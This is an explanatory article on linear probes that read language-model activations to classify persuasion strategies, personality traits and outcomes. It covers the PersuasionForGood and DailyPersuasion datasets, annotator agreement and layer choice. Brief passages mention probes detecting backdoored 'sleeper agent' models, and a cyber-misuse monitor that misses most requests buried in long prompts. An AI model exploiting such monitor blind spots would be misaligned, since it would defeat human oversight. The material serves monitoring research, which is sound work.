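# Linear probes for detecting persuasion strategies and personality traits in conversations

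## What a persuasion probe is and what it measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information those numbers contain. A persuasion probe is a linear probe used on conversations in which one speaker tries to change another's mind. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, processes the conversation. The probe takes the numbers the model has computed at some point in the text and returns a probability for each of a few labels, such as "emotional appeal" or "persuaded". Researchers have built persuasion probes since 2025, partly to sort large collections of dialogue with little computation and partly to learn what language models represent about persuasion.

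*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) includes a typical conversation, in which one speaker, the persuader, tries to get the other, the persuadee, to donate to the charity Save the Children. The persuader describes the charity's work. The persuadee asks whether it is legitimate, and the persuader says it is "highly rated by Charity Watch" and almost a hundred years old. The persuader then asks the persuadee to donate part of their earnings, and the persuadee answers, "I just can't see doing that." The persuader tries again by mentioning children dying in Syria. The persuadee replies, "I choose my own charities independently," and the two wish each other a good day.

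Researchers use a probe to identify which kind of appeal the persuader is making in such an exchange, what the persuadee is like, and whether the persuasion worked. A human reader can easily identify the outcome and the appeals here, since the rating lends the charity credibility and the mention of dying children appeals to emotion. Personality is much harder to judge, because someone who questions a charity may be disagreeable or merely careful, and ten short replies are hardly enough to tell which.

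Each question has its own probe and its own label set, the fixed list of categories the probe can assign. In the study by Jaipersaud and colleagues, the strategy probe's labels are logical, emotional and credibility appeals, a division that goes back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. The personality probes cover the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and label each one high or low. The outcome probe's labels are persuaded and not persuaded.

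### The numbers a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (often abbreviated MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that for layer $\ell$

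$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. The formula follows Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and like theirs it leaves out a rescaling step.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own, where whatever one layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it. The vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

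This design suits long conversations. Attention can carry information forward from any earlier token, so the vector at the last token of a turn may reflect a remark made ten turns before, and a probe that reads only that vector can respond to the remark. Because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, the activation at the end of turn 6 is the same whether the conversation stops there or continues to turn 20. A single pass through the transcript therefore gives a reading after every turn, or even after every token.

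The reader model is the model that supplies the activations. It need not have written any of the text, and it wrote none of the charity conversation.

### The formula, with a small example

A linear probe computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. $W$ is a table of weights with one row of $d$ numbers for each label, and $b$ holds one number per label, called the bias. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by the matching weight in that label's row, sums the products and adds the label's bias. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

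Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and training had produced the following weights.

| Label | Weights | Bias | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Emotional | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Credibility | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 |

The exponentials add up to 10.04, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probe would label this turn a credibility appeal, with a probability of 74%.

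Training finds the weights from labelled examples. For each example, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. Here the probe gave "credibility" a probability of about 0.74, so the loss is about 0.31 if that label is correct. If "emotional" is correct, the loss is 1.81. Gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats. With "credibility" as the correct label and a step size of 0.1, one step on this single example moves the credibility weights from (1, 0.5) to about (1.05, 0.53), lowers the scores of the other two labels, and raises the probability of credibility from 0.74 to 0.78. Training changes only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model frozen, so it cannot teach the model anything about persuasion.

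A probe is linear when the boundaries between its labels are straight. In the example, the probe gives credibility a higher score than emotion wherever $1.5h_1 - 0.5h_2$ exceeds 1, which is one side of a straight line. With thousands of numbers, the line becomes a flat surface. A more flexible classifier often performs better, but researchers accept the restriction to flat boundaries because, as Barez and colleagues point out, flexibility makes it hard to tell whether the model had encoded the property or the classifier computed it from other features.

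A linear probe can still fit its training set by chance when it has many more adjustable values than training examples. For a vector of 3,000 numbers, a three-way probe has 9,003 adjustable values, and Jaipersaud and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 100 examples per class, so only the probe's performance on conversations outside the training set counts as evidence.

The softmax probabilities also always add up to one, and the strategy labels don't include "none of these", so the probe has to assign even "Hello, how are you?" some mixture of logical, emotional and credibility appeal. The personality probes partly avoid this problem. They are five separate two-way classifiers, so a persuadee can score high on several traits or on none.

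### Scoring a probe with AUROC

A common measure of success on two-way questions such as "persuaded or not?" is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots a classifier's true alarms against its false alarms as the threshold for an alarm changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses as the definition. A perfect classifier reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

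For example, an outcome probe might score four conversations, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to two persuadees who donated and 0.6 and 0.2 to two who refused. Pairing each donor with each refuser makes four pairs. The donor has the higher score in every pair except the one that matches the donor at 0.4 with the refuser at 0.6. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. This is the convention of the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, from a 1940s rank test, which equals the AUROC, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains.

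AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would classify only two of the four conversations correctly. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for the donors and 0.7 and 0.6 for the refusers would give a perfect AUROC of 1, although a cut-off at 0.5 would count all four as persuaded. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of a donation, even when a probe's output is plotted turn by turn as a "probability of persuasion".

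### Where probing came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used the same softmax formula to probe image classifiers. The paper compares its probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without influencing it.

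In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images, while a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. Almost every block improved on the one before. A layer cannot add information about the image, because its only input is the output of earlier layers, so they explain the improvement by the form the information takes. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's raw code may contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, later layers put information into a form that a linear classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how usable that form is.

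They also probed a small handwritten-digit recognition network before any training. Its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. So a probe can do well even on vectors from an untrained network, and a good score should be compared with a baseline.

A probe can be trained to detect categories other than those the network learned to predict. Alain and Bengio described probing as asking whether a part of the model contains information about some factor. Later researchers probed for grammar, then for place and time, truth and political perspective. Persuasion was a natural candidate, given the worry about its misuse. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many language models will, on request, try to talk users into harmful beliefs or actions.

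The more practical reason is that probes need less computation than prompting. An analyst could question a language model after every turn, but for a conversation of 20 turns, with one question about strategy, one about the outcome and five about personality, that comes to 140 queries, and the model has to process a prompt for each. Seven probes need one pass through the transcript and 140 small multiplications. The size of the saving depends on the setting. The timing comparison by Jaipersaud and colleagues leaves out even the one pass, because it assumes that the activations already exist. This is fair for a company that monitors its own chatbot, whose model computes the activations anyway. A researcher with an archive of old transcripts has to run the pass and also needs labelled training examples. Prompting can also take fewer queries if the analyst puts several questions into one prompt.

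In a paper from August 2025, Jaipersaud and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply probing to persuasion. Their reader model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They trained the three kinds of probe on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on one set of human charity conversations and one of synthetic dialogues. For comparison, they prompted the reader model and GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, with the same questions. They concluded that probes match prompting in many cases and beat it in some, especially on strategy, with mixed results on personality. They measured the activations of a model reading other speakers' attempts to persuade, which is narrower than the question in their title of how language models persuade. They expect probes to be most useful on a model that is itself doing the persuading, but used existing transcripts for convenience.

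### Decodable information and used information

If a strategy probe labels new conversations correctly, information about the appeal is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the model's activations. This does not show that the model uses the information to predict the next word. Belinkov calls this gap a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score has no connection to what the model goes on to do. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information, which an earlier processing step left in the activations and no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that the residual stream holds much more information than the model's next-word predictions reveal.

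Belinkov and two colleagues tested this possibility. They built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's activations. Likewise, a language model's activations might encode that "highly rated by Charity Watch" is a credibility appeal, while the model uses other cues to predict the persuadee's reply.

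The probe may also have detected something other than the appeal. If credibility appeals in the training conversations tend to mention ratings and websites, a probe that detects those mentions will score well even if the model has no representation of credibility itself. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since the model may encode it in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

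According to Elhage and colleagues, each layer of a transformer begins by applying a linear transformation to the residual stream, and a linear probe does much the same. A later layer could therefore, in principle, pick out whatever the probe can. For this reason, *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, treats successful probing as a simple test of whether the model can exploit information as well as whether the information is present. But a model can fail to use information that it could exploit. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* combines probing with this kind of intervention. Its probes identify a direction in the activations that tracks which tasks a model prefers, and a further experiment adds that direction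 to the activations of one model, a procedure known as steering.

How much the gap matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, which is enough for an alarm, whether or not the model relies on the direction that the probe found. A monitor that flags emotional pressure in a chatbot's messages could work in the same way, but an explanation of how a language model persuades has to identify the information that the model acts on.

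## The conversations and the labels

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples it trains on, so what a strategy probe detects depends on who wrote the conversations and who labelled each turn as, for example, an emotional or a logical appeal. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes on conversations they generated themselves, then tested the probes on PersuasionForGood, a collection of human conversations about a charity, and DailyPersuasion, which GPT-4 wrote.

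| | Training set | PersuasionForGood | DailyPersuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | Pairs of paid online workers | GPT-4 |
| Subjects | Requests at work, at school, in the family and in the neighbourhood | A donation to Save the Children | Everyday requests, often between friends or colleagues |
| Length | 6 to 8 turns of about 100 words in the published samples | About 20 turns of about 19 words | About 10 turns |
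| Source of the outcome label | The persuadee's instructions | A donation decision | GPT's reading of the transcript |

### A scripted training set

Each training conversation has a setting, made up of a context, a topic and a pair of roles. The published lists contain four contexts (workplace, education, family and community), each with four topics, such as investing in AI or choosing a vacation destination, and three pairs of roles, such as a child persuading a parent. Both speakers also have an archetype. The persuader may be a Rationalist, who relies on data and logic, an Empath, who appeals to emotion, an Aggressor or a Diplomat. The persuadee may be an Open-Minded Skeptic, a Traditionalist, a Pragmatist or a Contrarian. These lists allow 768 combinations, and the dataset has roughly 100 conversations per class. Without this variety, a probe could learn to associate being persuaded with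 a particular role, such as being a parent rather than a manager.

The script also sets the outcome. In the one template that Jaipersaud and colleagues published, a resident asks the board of a homeowners' association to change the neighbourhood rules. The board member is instructed to accept clearly on the third reply, which is the sixth and last turn. The researchers therefore have a label before the conversation is generated and need no annotator, provided that the model follows the script. In their published sample, the model follows it only partly. A teacher asks a principal to adopt a new teaching method, and the principal is supposed to hold back until turn 8 and then accept. On turn 8 the principal is "feeling more optimistic" and wants to discuss next steps. The file lists the target outcome as success, but a reader could as easily conclude that the principal hasn't decided.

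The paper contains no template for the strategy or personality labels, so it is less clear how they were produced. Jaipersaud and colleagues describe simulating conversations "conditioned on" traits and strategies, which suggests that the labels came from instructions, such as telling the persuader to appeal to emotion. But they also report a temperature setting for prompts that generate persuasion, personality and strategy labels, so a model may have labelled some of the conversations afterwards.

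The two methods can give different labels to the same text. The teacher in the sample is an Empath, instructed to use emotional appeal. She does so in her first turn, inviting the principal to imagine a classroom where every child feels valued, but from turn 3 on she cites research, a 20% rise in test scores, training workshops and plans for measuring results. If her archetype had supplied the strategy label, a probe trained on this conversation would have learned to classify statistics as emotional appeal. The paper doesn't indicate that archetypes were used as strategy labels, but any label taken from an instruction could be wrong in the same way.

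*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives an idea of how large the risk is. In its simulations, language-model agents wrote a plan and then a message, and a GPT-5-mini classifier labelled the persuasive principles in both. Only 72.7% of the principles in the plans also appeared in the messages. Classifier errors may explain some of the gap, since human evaluators judged 87.3% of the labels correct.

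Two smaller details are also unclear. Jaipersaud and colleagues say GPT-4o wrote the training set, but the printed template and the sample transcript both list gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. They also say they generated each dialogue with a single two-message prompt, but the sample has a separate persona for each speaker and a timestamp every two or three seconds, as if the model had written it turn by turn. Neither discrepancy undermines the results, but anyone reproducing the training set would have to guess which model and prompting method to use.

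### Human conversations about a charity

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected 1,017 conversations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants first filled in questionnaires on their personality, moral views, values and decision style, including 25 questions on the Big Five. The researchers then randomly assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee. They gave persuaders tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, so the appeals are not entirely spontaneous. Persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity.

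Each participant had to take at least ten turns. Jaipersaud and colleagues count every message as a turn, so conversations in their study have about 20 turns. The rule kept some people talking after they had made up their minds. One persuadee pledged 50 cents in message 12 and asked in message 20 whether the task should have ended already.

After the chat, each participant privately entered how much of their task payment to donate. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something. The private entry often contradicted what the persuadee had said in the chat. In the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues annotated in detail, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing.

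Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' messages for ten strategies. They labelled each sentence separately because about half of the turns contained several sentences with different purposes.

| Strategy | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | 779 | The charity is highly rated |
| Donation information | 362 | The donation comes out of your task payment |
| Logical appeal | 325 | Your donation could help many young children |
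| Emotion appeal | 237 | Millions of Syrian children face daily violence |
| Task-related inquiry | 180 | What do you think of the charity? |
| Source-related inquiry | 167 | Have you heard of Save the Children? |
| Personal-related inquiry | 151 | Do you have kids? |
| Self-modeling | 150 | I will match your donation |
| Foot-in-the-door | 134 | Even a small donation is a lot |
| Personal story | 91 | My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with donations |

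Another 1,737 sentences, 40% of the total, had no strategy label. They include greetings, thanks and the request for a donation itself, which Wang and colleagues did not label as a strategy because every persuader has to make it.

### GPT-4's everyday conversations

DailyPersuasion, which Chuhao Jin and colleagues published in 2024, covers a wider range of subjects. In one dialogue, Sophia suggests meditation and exercise to Kyle, who is struggling after a breakup. Kyle doesn't exercise much, but he agrees to try after Sophia mentions studies and experts. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues in several stages, with explicit strategies and reasoning about each turn.

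The speakers in DailyPersuasion are fictional, so there is no real behaviour to record, and Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT's judgement of each transcript as the outcome label. Most of the dialogues end in agreement, as do many in PersuasionForGood, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra refusals for both test sets. DailyPersuasion also resembles the training set, with fluent, polite speakers who get to the point at once. It therefore tests whether a probe works on new topics, while PersuasionForGood also tests whether it works with typing errors, small talk and people taking part for a two-dollar payment.

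### Other ways to name a strategy

The strategy probe's three labels are one of many ways to classify persuasion. A popular alternative, used in *Belief Cascades*, is psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of six principles, which sorts appeals by why people comply. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (commitment), follow others (social proof), say yes to those they like (liking), defer to experts (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). "Highly rated by Charity Watch" is a credibility appeal in the three-way scheme and an appeal to authority in Cialdini's. "I will match your donation" could be reciprocity in Cialdini's scheme, but Wang and colleagues call it self-modeling, and it is hard to place in the three-way scheme.

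Taxonomies of manipulation also consider whether the persuader is being honest, which neither Aristotle's list nor Cialdini's settles. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 15 strategies in three groups. The first group distorts information, through strategies such as fabrication, faked authority and obfuscation. The second exploits feelings, through strategies such as emotional blackmail, false urgency and encouraging dependency. The third serves a hidden plan and includes bluffing and "feint and bait". A judge scores each strategy separately from 0 to 10, so a conversation can contain several strategies or none, which a three-way softmax does not allow. The judge also reads the private reasoning of the model under test, because the model's messages alone may not reveal its intent.

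In one PersuasionForGood conversation, a persuader who is asked what share of donations reaches the children answers "one hundred percent". In another, a persuader puts the figure for the same charity at 86%. Both answers are credibility appeals, or perhaps logical ones. At least one is false, and if the persuader made it up, *CogManip* has a label for that. To apply it, the annotator would need to know facts about the charity and the persuader that the transcript doesn't contain. The same limit applies to a probe on the reader model's activations, except where the model happens to encode the facts.

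*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which vulnerabilities it exploits and how closely it targets the individual, and treats harmfulness as a separate question. Shen and colleagues measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after a conversation with GPT-4o, and compared the changes with nine scores from existing tests for manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Only one score, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). So a correct strategy label describes what a speaker tried, which may have little to do with how much the listener's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues list the probing study among the frameworks they evaluated, but their results table has no entry for it.

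### Whether three appeals are a basis

Jaipersaud and colleagues justify using only three appeals by calling them a "minimal basis" into which all other strategies fit. The term comes from linear algebra, where a basis is a smallest set of vectors that can be combined to produce every vector in a space. For persuasion, it should mean at least that every strategy is one of the three appeals or a mixture of them. The paper's examples of more granular strategies, foot-in-the-door and task-related inquiry, are both good tests of this claim.

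A persuader using foot-in-the-door might ask for ten cents, wait for a yes, and then ask for a dollar. The persuader doesn't have to give a reason, arouse a feeling or vouch for anyone. If the technique works, it does so because the listener has already agreed once, so it fits easily under Cialdini's commitment principle. A label for a single turn can't capture the technique because it consists of two requests in a certain order.

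The data give the claim some support, though. When Wang and colleagues trained their own classifier on the ten strategies, it sometimes labeled foot-in-the-door sentences as logical appeals. Persuaders often argue for the small donation while asking for it, as in "Even five cents can help save children's life." A three-way probe could reasonably label that sentence logical because it contains an argument, but the label would miss the foot-in-the-door technique.

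Questions are harder to classify. "Do you have kids?" is not an argument, an emotional appeal or a credential. According to Wang and colleagues, persuaders ask such questions to build a relationship and to find out which appeal would suit the listener, so the persuader may not have chosen an appeal yet. One could still label the question as preparation for an emotional appeal, just as "Have you heard of Save the Children?" prepares a credibility appeal. But a probe applied at the end of the question, with no access to what comes next, would then have to predict that appeal.

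Nearly half of the strategy sentences in PersuasionForGood fall outside the three classical appeals, which account for 1,341 of the 2,576, or 52%. The three kinds of question make up 19%, and donation information 14%. Donation information, which a three-way probe has no label for, was the only strategy of the ten with a statistically significant link to whether the persuadee donated. Wang and colleagues point out that it may not have caused the donations, since people who already wanted to give would have asked how.

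Aristotle was writing mainly about speeches, in which one person talks and the audience listens. Foot-in-the-door and questions depend on a listener who answers, which helps explain why his list has no obvious place for them. The three appeals are reasonable coarse labels for sentences that make an appeal, but they leave out too much of what persuaders do in a conversation.

### Cohen's kappa

Even with a fixed list of labels, annotators may disagree about which one applies. Wang and colleagues give "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today" as an example of a logical appeal, but many readers would surely call it emotional.

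The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. It flatters them, because annotators who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

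Suppose a human and a model each label the same 100 turns, with the following invented results.

| | Human: credibility | Human: logical | Human: emotional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: credibility | 36 | 7 | 7 | 50 |
| Model: logical | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| Model: emotional | 7 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 36 + 11 + 11 = 58 turns, so $p_o$ is 0.58. Both use "credibility" half the time and each of the other two labels a quarter of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Kappa is therefore (0.58 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or about 0.33.

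Jaipersaud and colleagues report the same value, 0.33, for agreement between GPT-4 and a human annotator on the strategies in PersuasionForGood. Their counts may be quite different from those in the example, but the example shows what such a value can mean, with the model agreeing on only 11 of the 25 turns that the human labels emotional.

Annotators often agree more on other datasets. *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media Messages* (Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues, 2026) uses PolarIs, a collection of 15,588 sentences from Reddit and X. An expert and trained annotators labelled the sentences for ethos (credibility), with a kappa of 0.78, and pathos (emotion), with a kappa of 0.53. This fits the intuition that a reference to someone's credibility is easier to spot than an attempt to arouse a feeling.

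However, the comparison with 0.33 is loose. The PolarIs figures measure agreement between people, who answered separate questions about ethos and pathos and could choose "neutral". Kappa also depends on how common each label is. When Gajewska and colleagues had two experts label 100 other texts, the experts agreed on 71% of them for ethos and 69% for pathos, but the kappas were only 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers attribute the low kappas partly to labels that occurred just five to ten times. In PersuasionForGood, credibility makes up 58% of the sentences with a classical appeal, which also raises chance agreement and makes a high kappa harder to reach.

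Datasets can also define the same label differently. In PolarIs, a sentence counts as ethos if it supports or attacks anyone's character, for example by comparing CNN to junk food. In EU DisinfoTest, ethos means that writers use someone else's authority to support their own claims, for example by citing a Nobel laureate. Gajewska and colleagues trained a classifier on PolarIs. Its F1 score for ethos, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and is at most 1, was 0.93 on held-out PolarIs sentences and 0.64 on EU DisinfoTest. They attribute most of the drop to the difference in definitions.

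### Why the agreement was so low

Jaipersaud and colleagues attribute the 0.33 to the inherent subjectivity of persuasion strategies and cite other annotation projects with similar problems. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the four coders who labelled PersuasionForGood reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 for every category. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure like kappa that also works for more than two annotators. People can evidently agree on these labels fairly well, even with ten strategies to choose from.

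The coders had the advantage of having helped to write the definitions and discussed their disagreements on ten conversations. After two rounds of practice, they reached an agreement of 0.70 on five more. They then coded the remaining conversations separately, and Wang and colleagues give no agreement figure for those. Agreement on the full dataset may well be lower than 0.70.

GPT-4 worked from a prompt and may have applied a different definition of each appeal, or the comparison may have been distorted by the reduction of ten strategies to three, which Jaipersaud and colleagues don't describe. If they counted "Do you have kids?" as an emotional appeal and GPT-4 didn't, the disagreement would come from the label set rather than from how anyone read the sentence. It is also unclear which model they mean, since they sometimes shorten GPT-4.1-nano to "GPT-4".

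Agreement on outcomes was much higher, with a kappa of 0.80 between GPT's labels and the first author's on 50 DailyPersuasion dialogues. The first author was checking labels that GPT had already assigned, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch, but an outcome such as whether Kyle agreed to try meditation is also easier to judge.

### Probes trained or scored on disputed labels

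Disagreement among annotators limits how good a probe can look. In the invented table, a probe that matched the human on every turn would be right only 58% of the time by the model's labels. More generally, suppose that a two-way probe is right with probability $a$, and that the labels used to score it are wrong with probability $e$, independently of the probe's own mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then

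$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e,$$

because the probe also gets credit when it and the label are both wrong. With 20% wrong labels, a probe with a true accuracy of 90% appears to have 74%, and one with 80% appears to have 68%. The scores fall, and the difference between the probes shrinks from ten points to six, so it takes more test data to tell which is better.

Random mistakes in the training labels partly cancel out because they pull the probe's weights in different directions. With enough examples, a probe can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, but some of the mistakes' effect will remain when there are only about 100 examples per class.

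Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because they can raise a probe's score. If an annotator labels every mention of children as an emotional appeal, a probe trained on those labels will learn to detect mentions of children, and it will score well when tested on the same annotator's labels. More data labeled the same way won't help, because the new labels will repeat the mistake.

In response to the low agreement, Jaipersaud and colleagues set the human strategy labels aside and measured how closely the probe's output matched that of GPT-4.1-nano. A reference model may label more consistently than a group of people, but it can be consistently wrong. The training conversations also came from a GPT model, so the probe and the reference model may both classify text as an emotional appeal when human coders would not. The 300 annotated conversations in PersuasionForGood could be used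 to check this, at least for the 1,341 sentences that the coders labelled as logical, emotional or credibility appeals.

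## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the train and test split

A transcript of 500 tokens passes through 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, so the model computes 14,000 activations for it. Before training a probe on labelled conversations, researchers must choose which of these activations to use and which conversations to keep for testing. Both choices can change the probe's score even when the model's representations stay the same.

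### The recipe

Jaipersaud and colleagues run each transcript through Llama-3.2-3B and take the residual stream after one layer has added its output. Each activation is a vector of 3,072 numbers. They fit the probe's weights with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, at a learning rate of 0.001. Training tends to converge within a few passes through the training set.

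The paper gives the layer as "26/30", but the model's published configuration lists 28 layers. Counting the embedding step before the first layer and the normalisation step after the last would make 30, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. Depending on where the count starts, "26" could be the 25th, 26th or 27th layer. The results probably don't depend much on which it was, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and activations in neighbouring layers tend to be similar.

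The appendix also lists a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the linear formula doesn't include one. If the ReLU acts on the label scores just before the softmax, scores of −3, −1 and 2 would become 0, 0 and 2, and the probability of the winning label would drop from 95% to 79%. If it sits between two sets of weights, the probe is a small neural network whose boundaries between labels can bend, and its success is weaker evidence that the model encodes persuasion linearly. The ReLU may be left over from a general training script, since the main text describes ordinary logistic regression.

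### The layer sweep

Jaipersaud and colleagues chose the layer by training outcome probes at different layers and comparing the probes' accuracy on their own synthetic conversations and on DailyPersuasion. The middle-to-late layers did best on DailyPersuasion, so the researchers used layer 26 for all the probes, including those for strategy and personality. They don't report a similar comparison for strategy or personality, and the best layer for detecting agreement may not be the best one for detecting an emotional appeal.

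Even for a single task, the best layer can depend on the classifier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried six kinds of classifier at layers 23, 26 and 30 of a large Reflection AI model. Each classifier was meant to detect requests for help with hacking and the model's compliance with them. Layer 26 was best for three of the classifiers and layer 30 for the other three.

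The differences between layers can also be smaller than the sampling error. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained linear probes to detect toxic comments at five layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The first layer was the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.82 on the test set, and the other four scored between 0.84 and 0.85. With only 300 test comments, the sampling error was about 0.02, so Khatri concluded that the results did not identify a best layer.

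### Selection on test data

DailyPersuasion was also one of the two test sets. Choosing the layer that scores best on a test set and then reporting that score makes the probe look better than it is, because the top score is usually partly due to chance.

If probes at all 28 layers had a true accuracy of 90%, and each were tested on a fresh sample of 186 dialogues, the number used for the main DailyPersuasion result, their scores would vary by about two percentage points either way, and the best would be about 94%. In practice every layer is tested on the same dialogues, and neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the scores would vary less from layer to layer and the best score would exceed the true accuracy by less.

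The remedy is a third set of data, the validation set. Researchers fit the weights on the training set, choose the layer on the validation set, and use the test set only for the final score. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at six depths on one dataset and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the validation part of a second dataset. Using a second dataset also favours layers whose probes work on new data. In its tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) chose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the alarm threshold without using test performance.

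Selecting a probe on the test data can make its reported error misleadingly low. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. The best of the 100 on the test data was often much better than the one they had kept. They could have reported that lower error by choosing on the test data, but they had no legitimate way to identify that starting point in advance.

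Jaipersaud and colleagues could have avoided the problem by setting some of their DailyPersuasion dialogues aside for the layer sweep, since they had at least 557. The choice of layer may have inflated their results on DailyPersuasion, but not their scores on the human conversations in PersuasionForGood, which they didn't use to choose the layer.

### After each token, turn or conversation

A probe can give a reading after every token, after every turn or once at the end of the conversation. Jaipersaud and colleagues usually take a reading after every turn. A single reading at the end can't show when the persuadee changed their mind, while a reading after every token may be based on half a sentence. In one PersuasionForGood conversation, the persuadee writes, "I would like to donate $0," and explains that they don't trust non-profits. A reading after "I would like to donate" might well indicate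 successful persuasion and would have to change two tokens later, whereas a reading at the end of the turn would cover the whole refusal.

However, the main probe was trained on entire conversations, while a turn-by-turn reading after turn 4 applies it to one that has barely begun. Low scores on early turns may therefore reflect this mismatch as well as a lack of evidence about the outcome.

A probe can average over many tokens instead of reading one, and a later study of rhetorical questions compares averaging with reading the last token. Averaging works badly when the relevant passage is short and the text is long. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by averaging over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of these requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, where hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code surrounded the request.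 Taking the highest value of a moving average instead cut the misses on long prompts to 2%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 14%. Averaging over a charity conversation of about 400 words would dilute an appeal far less.

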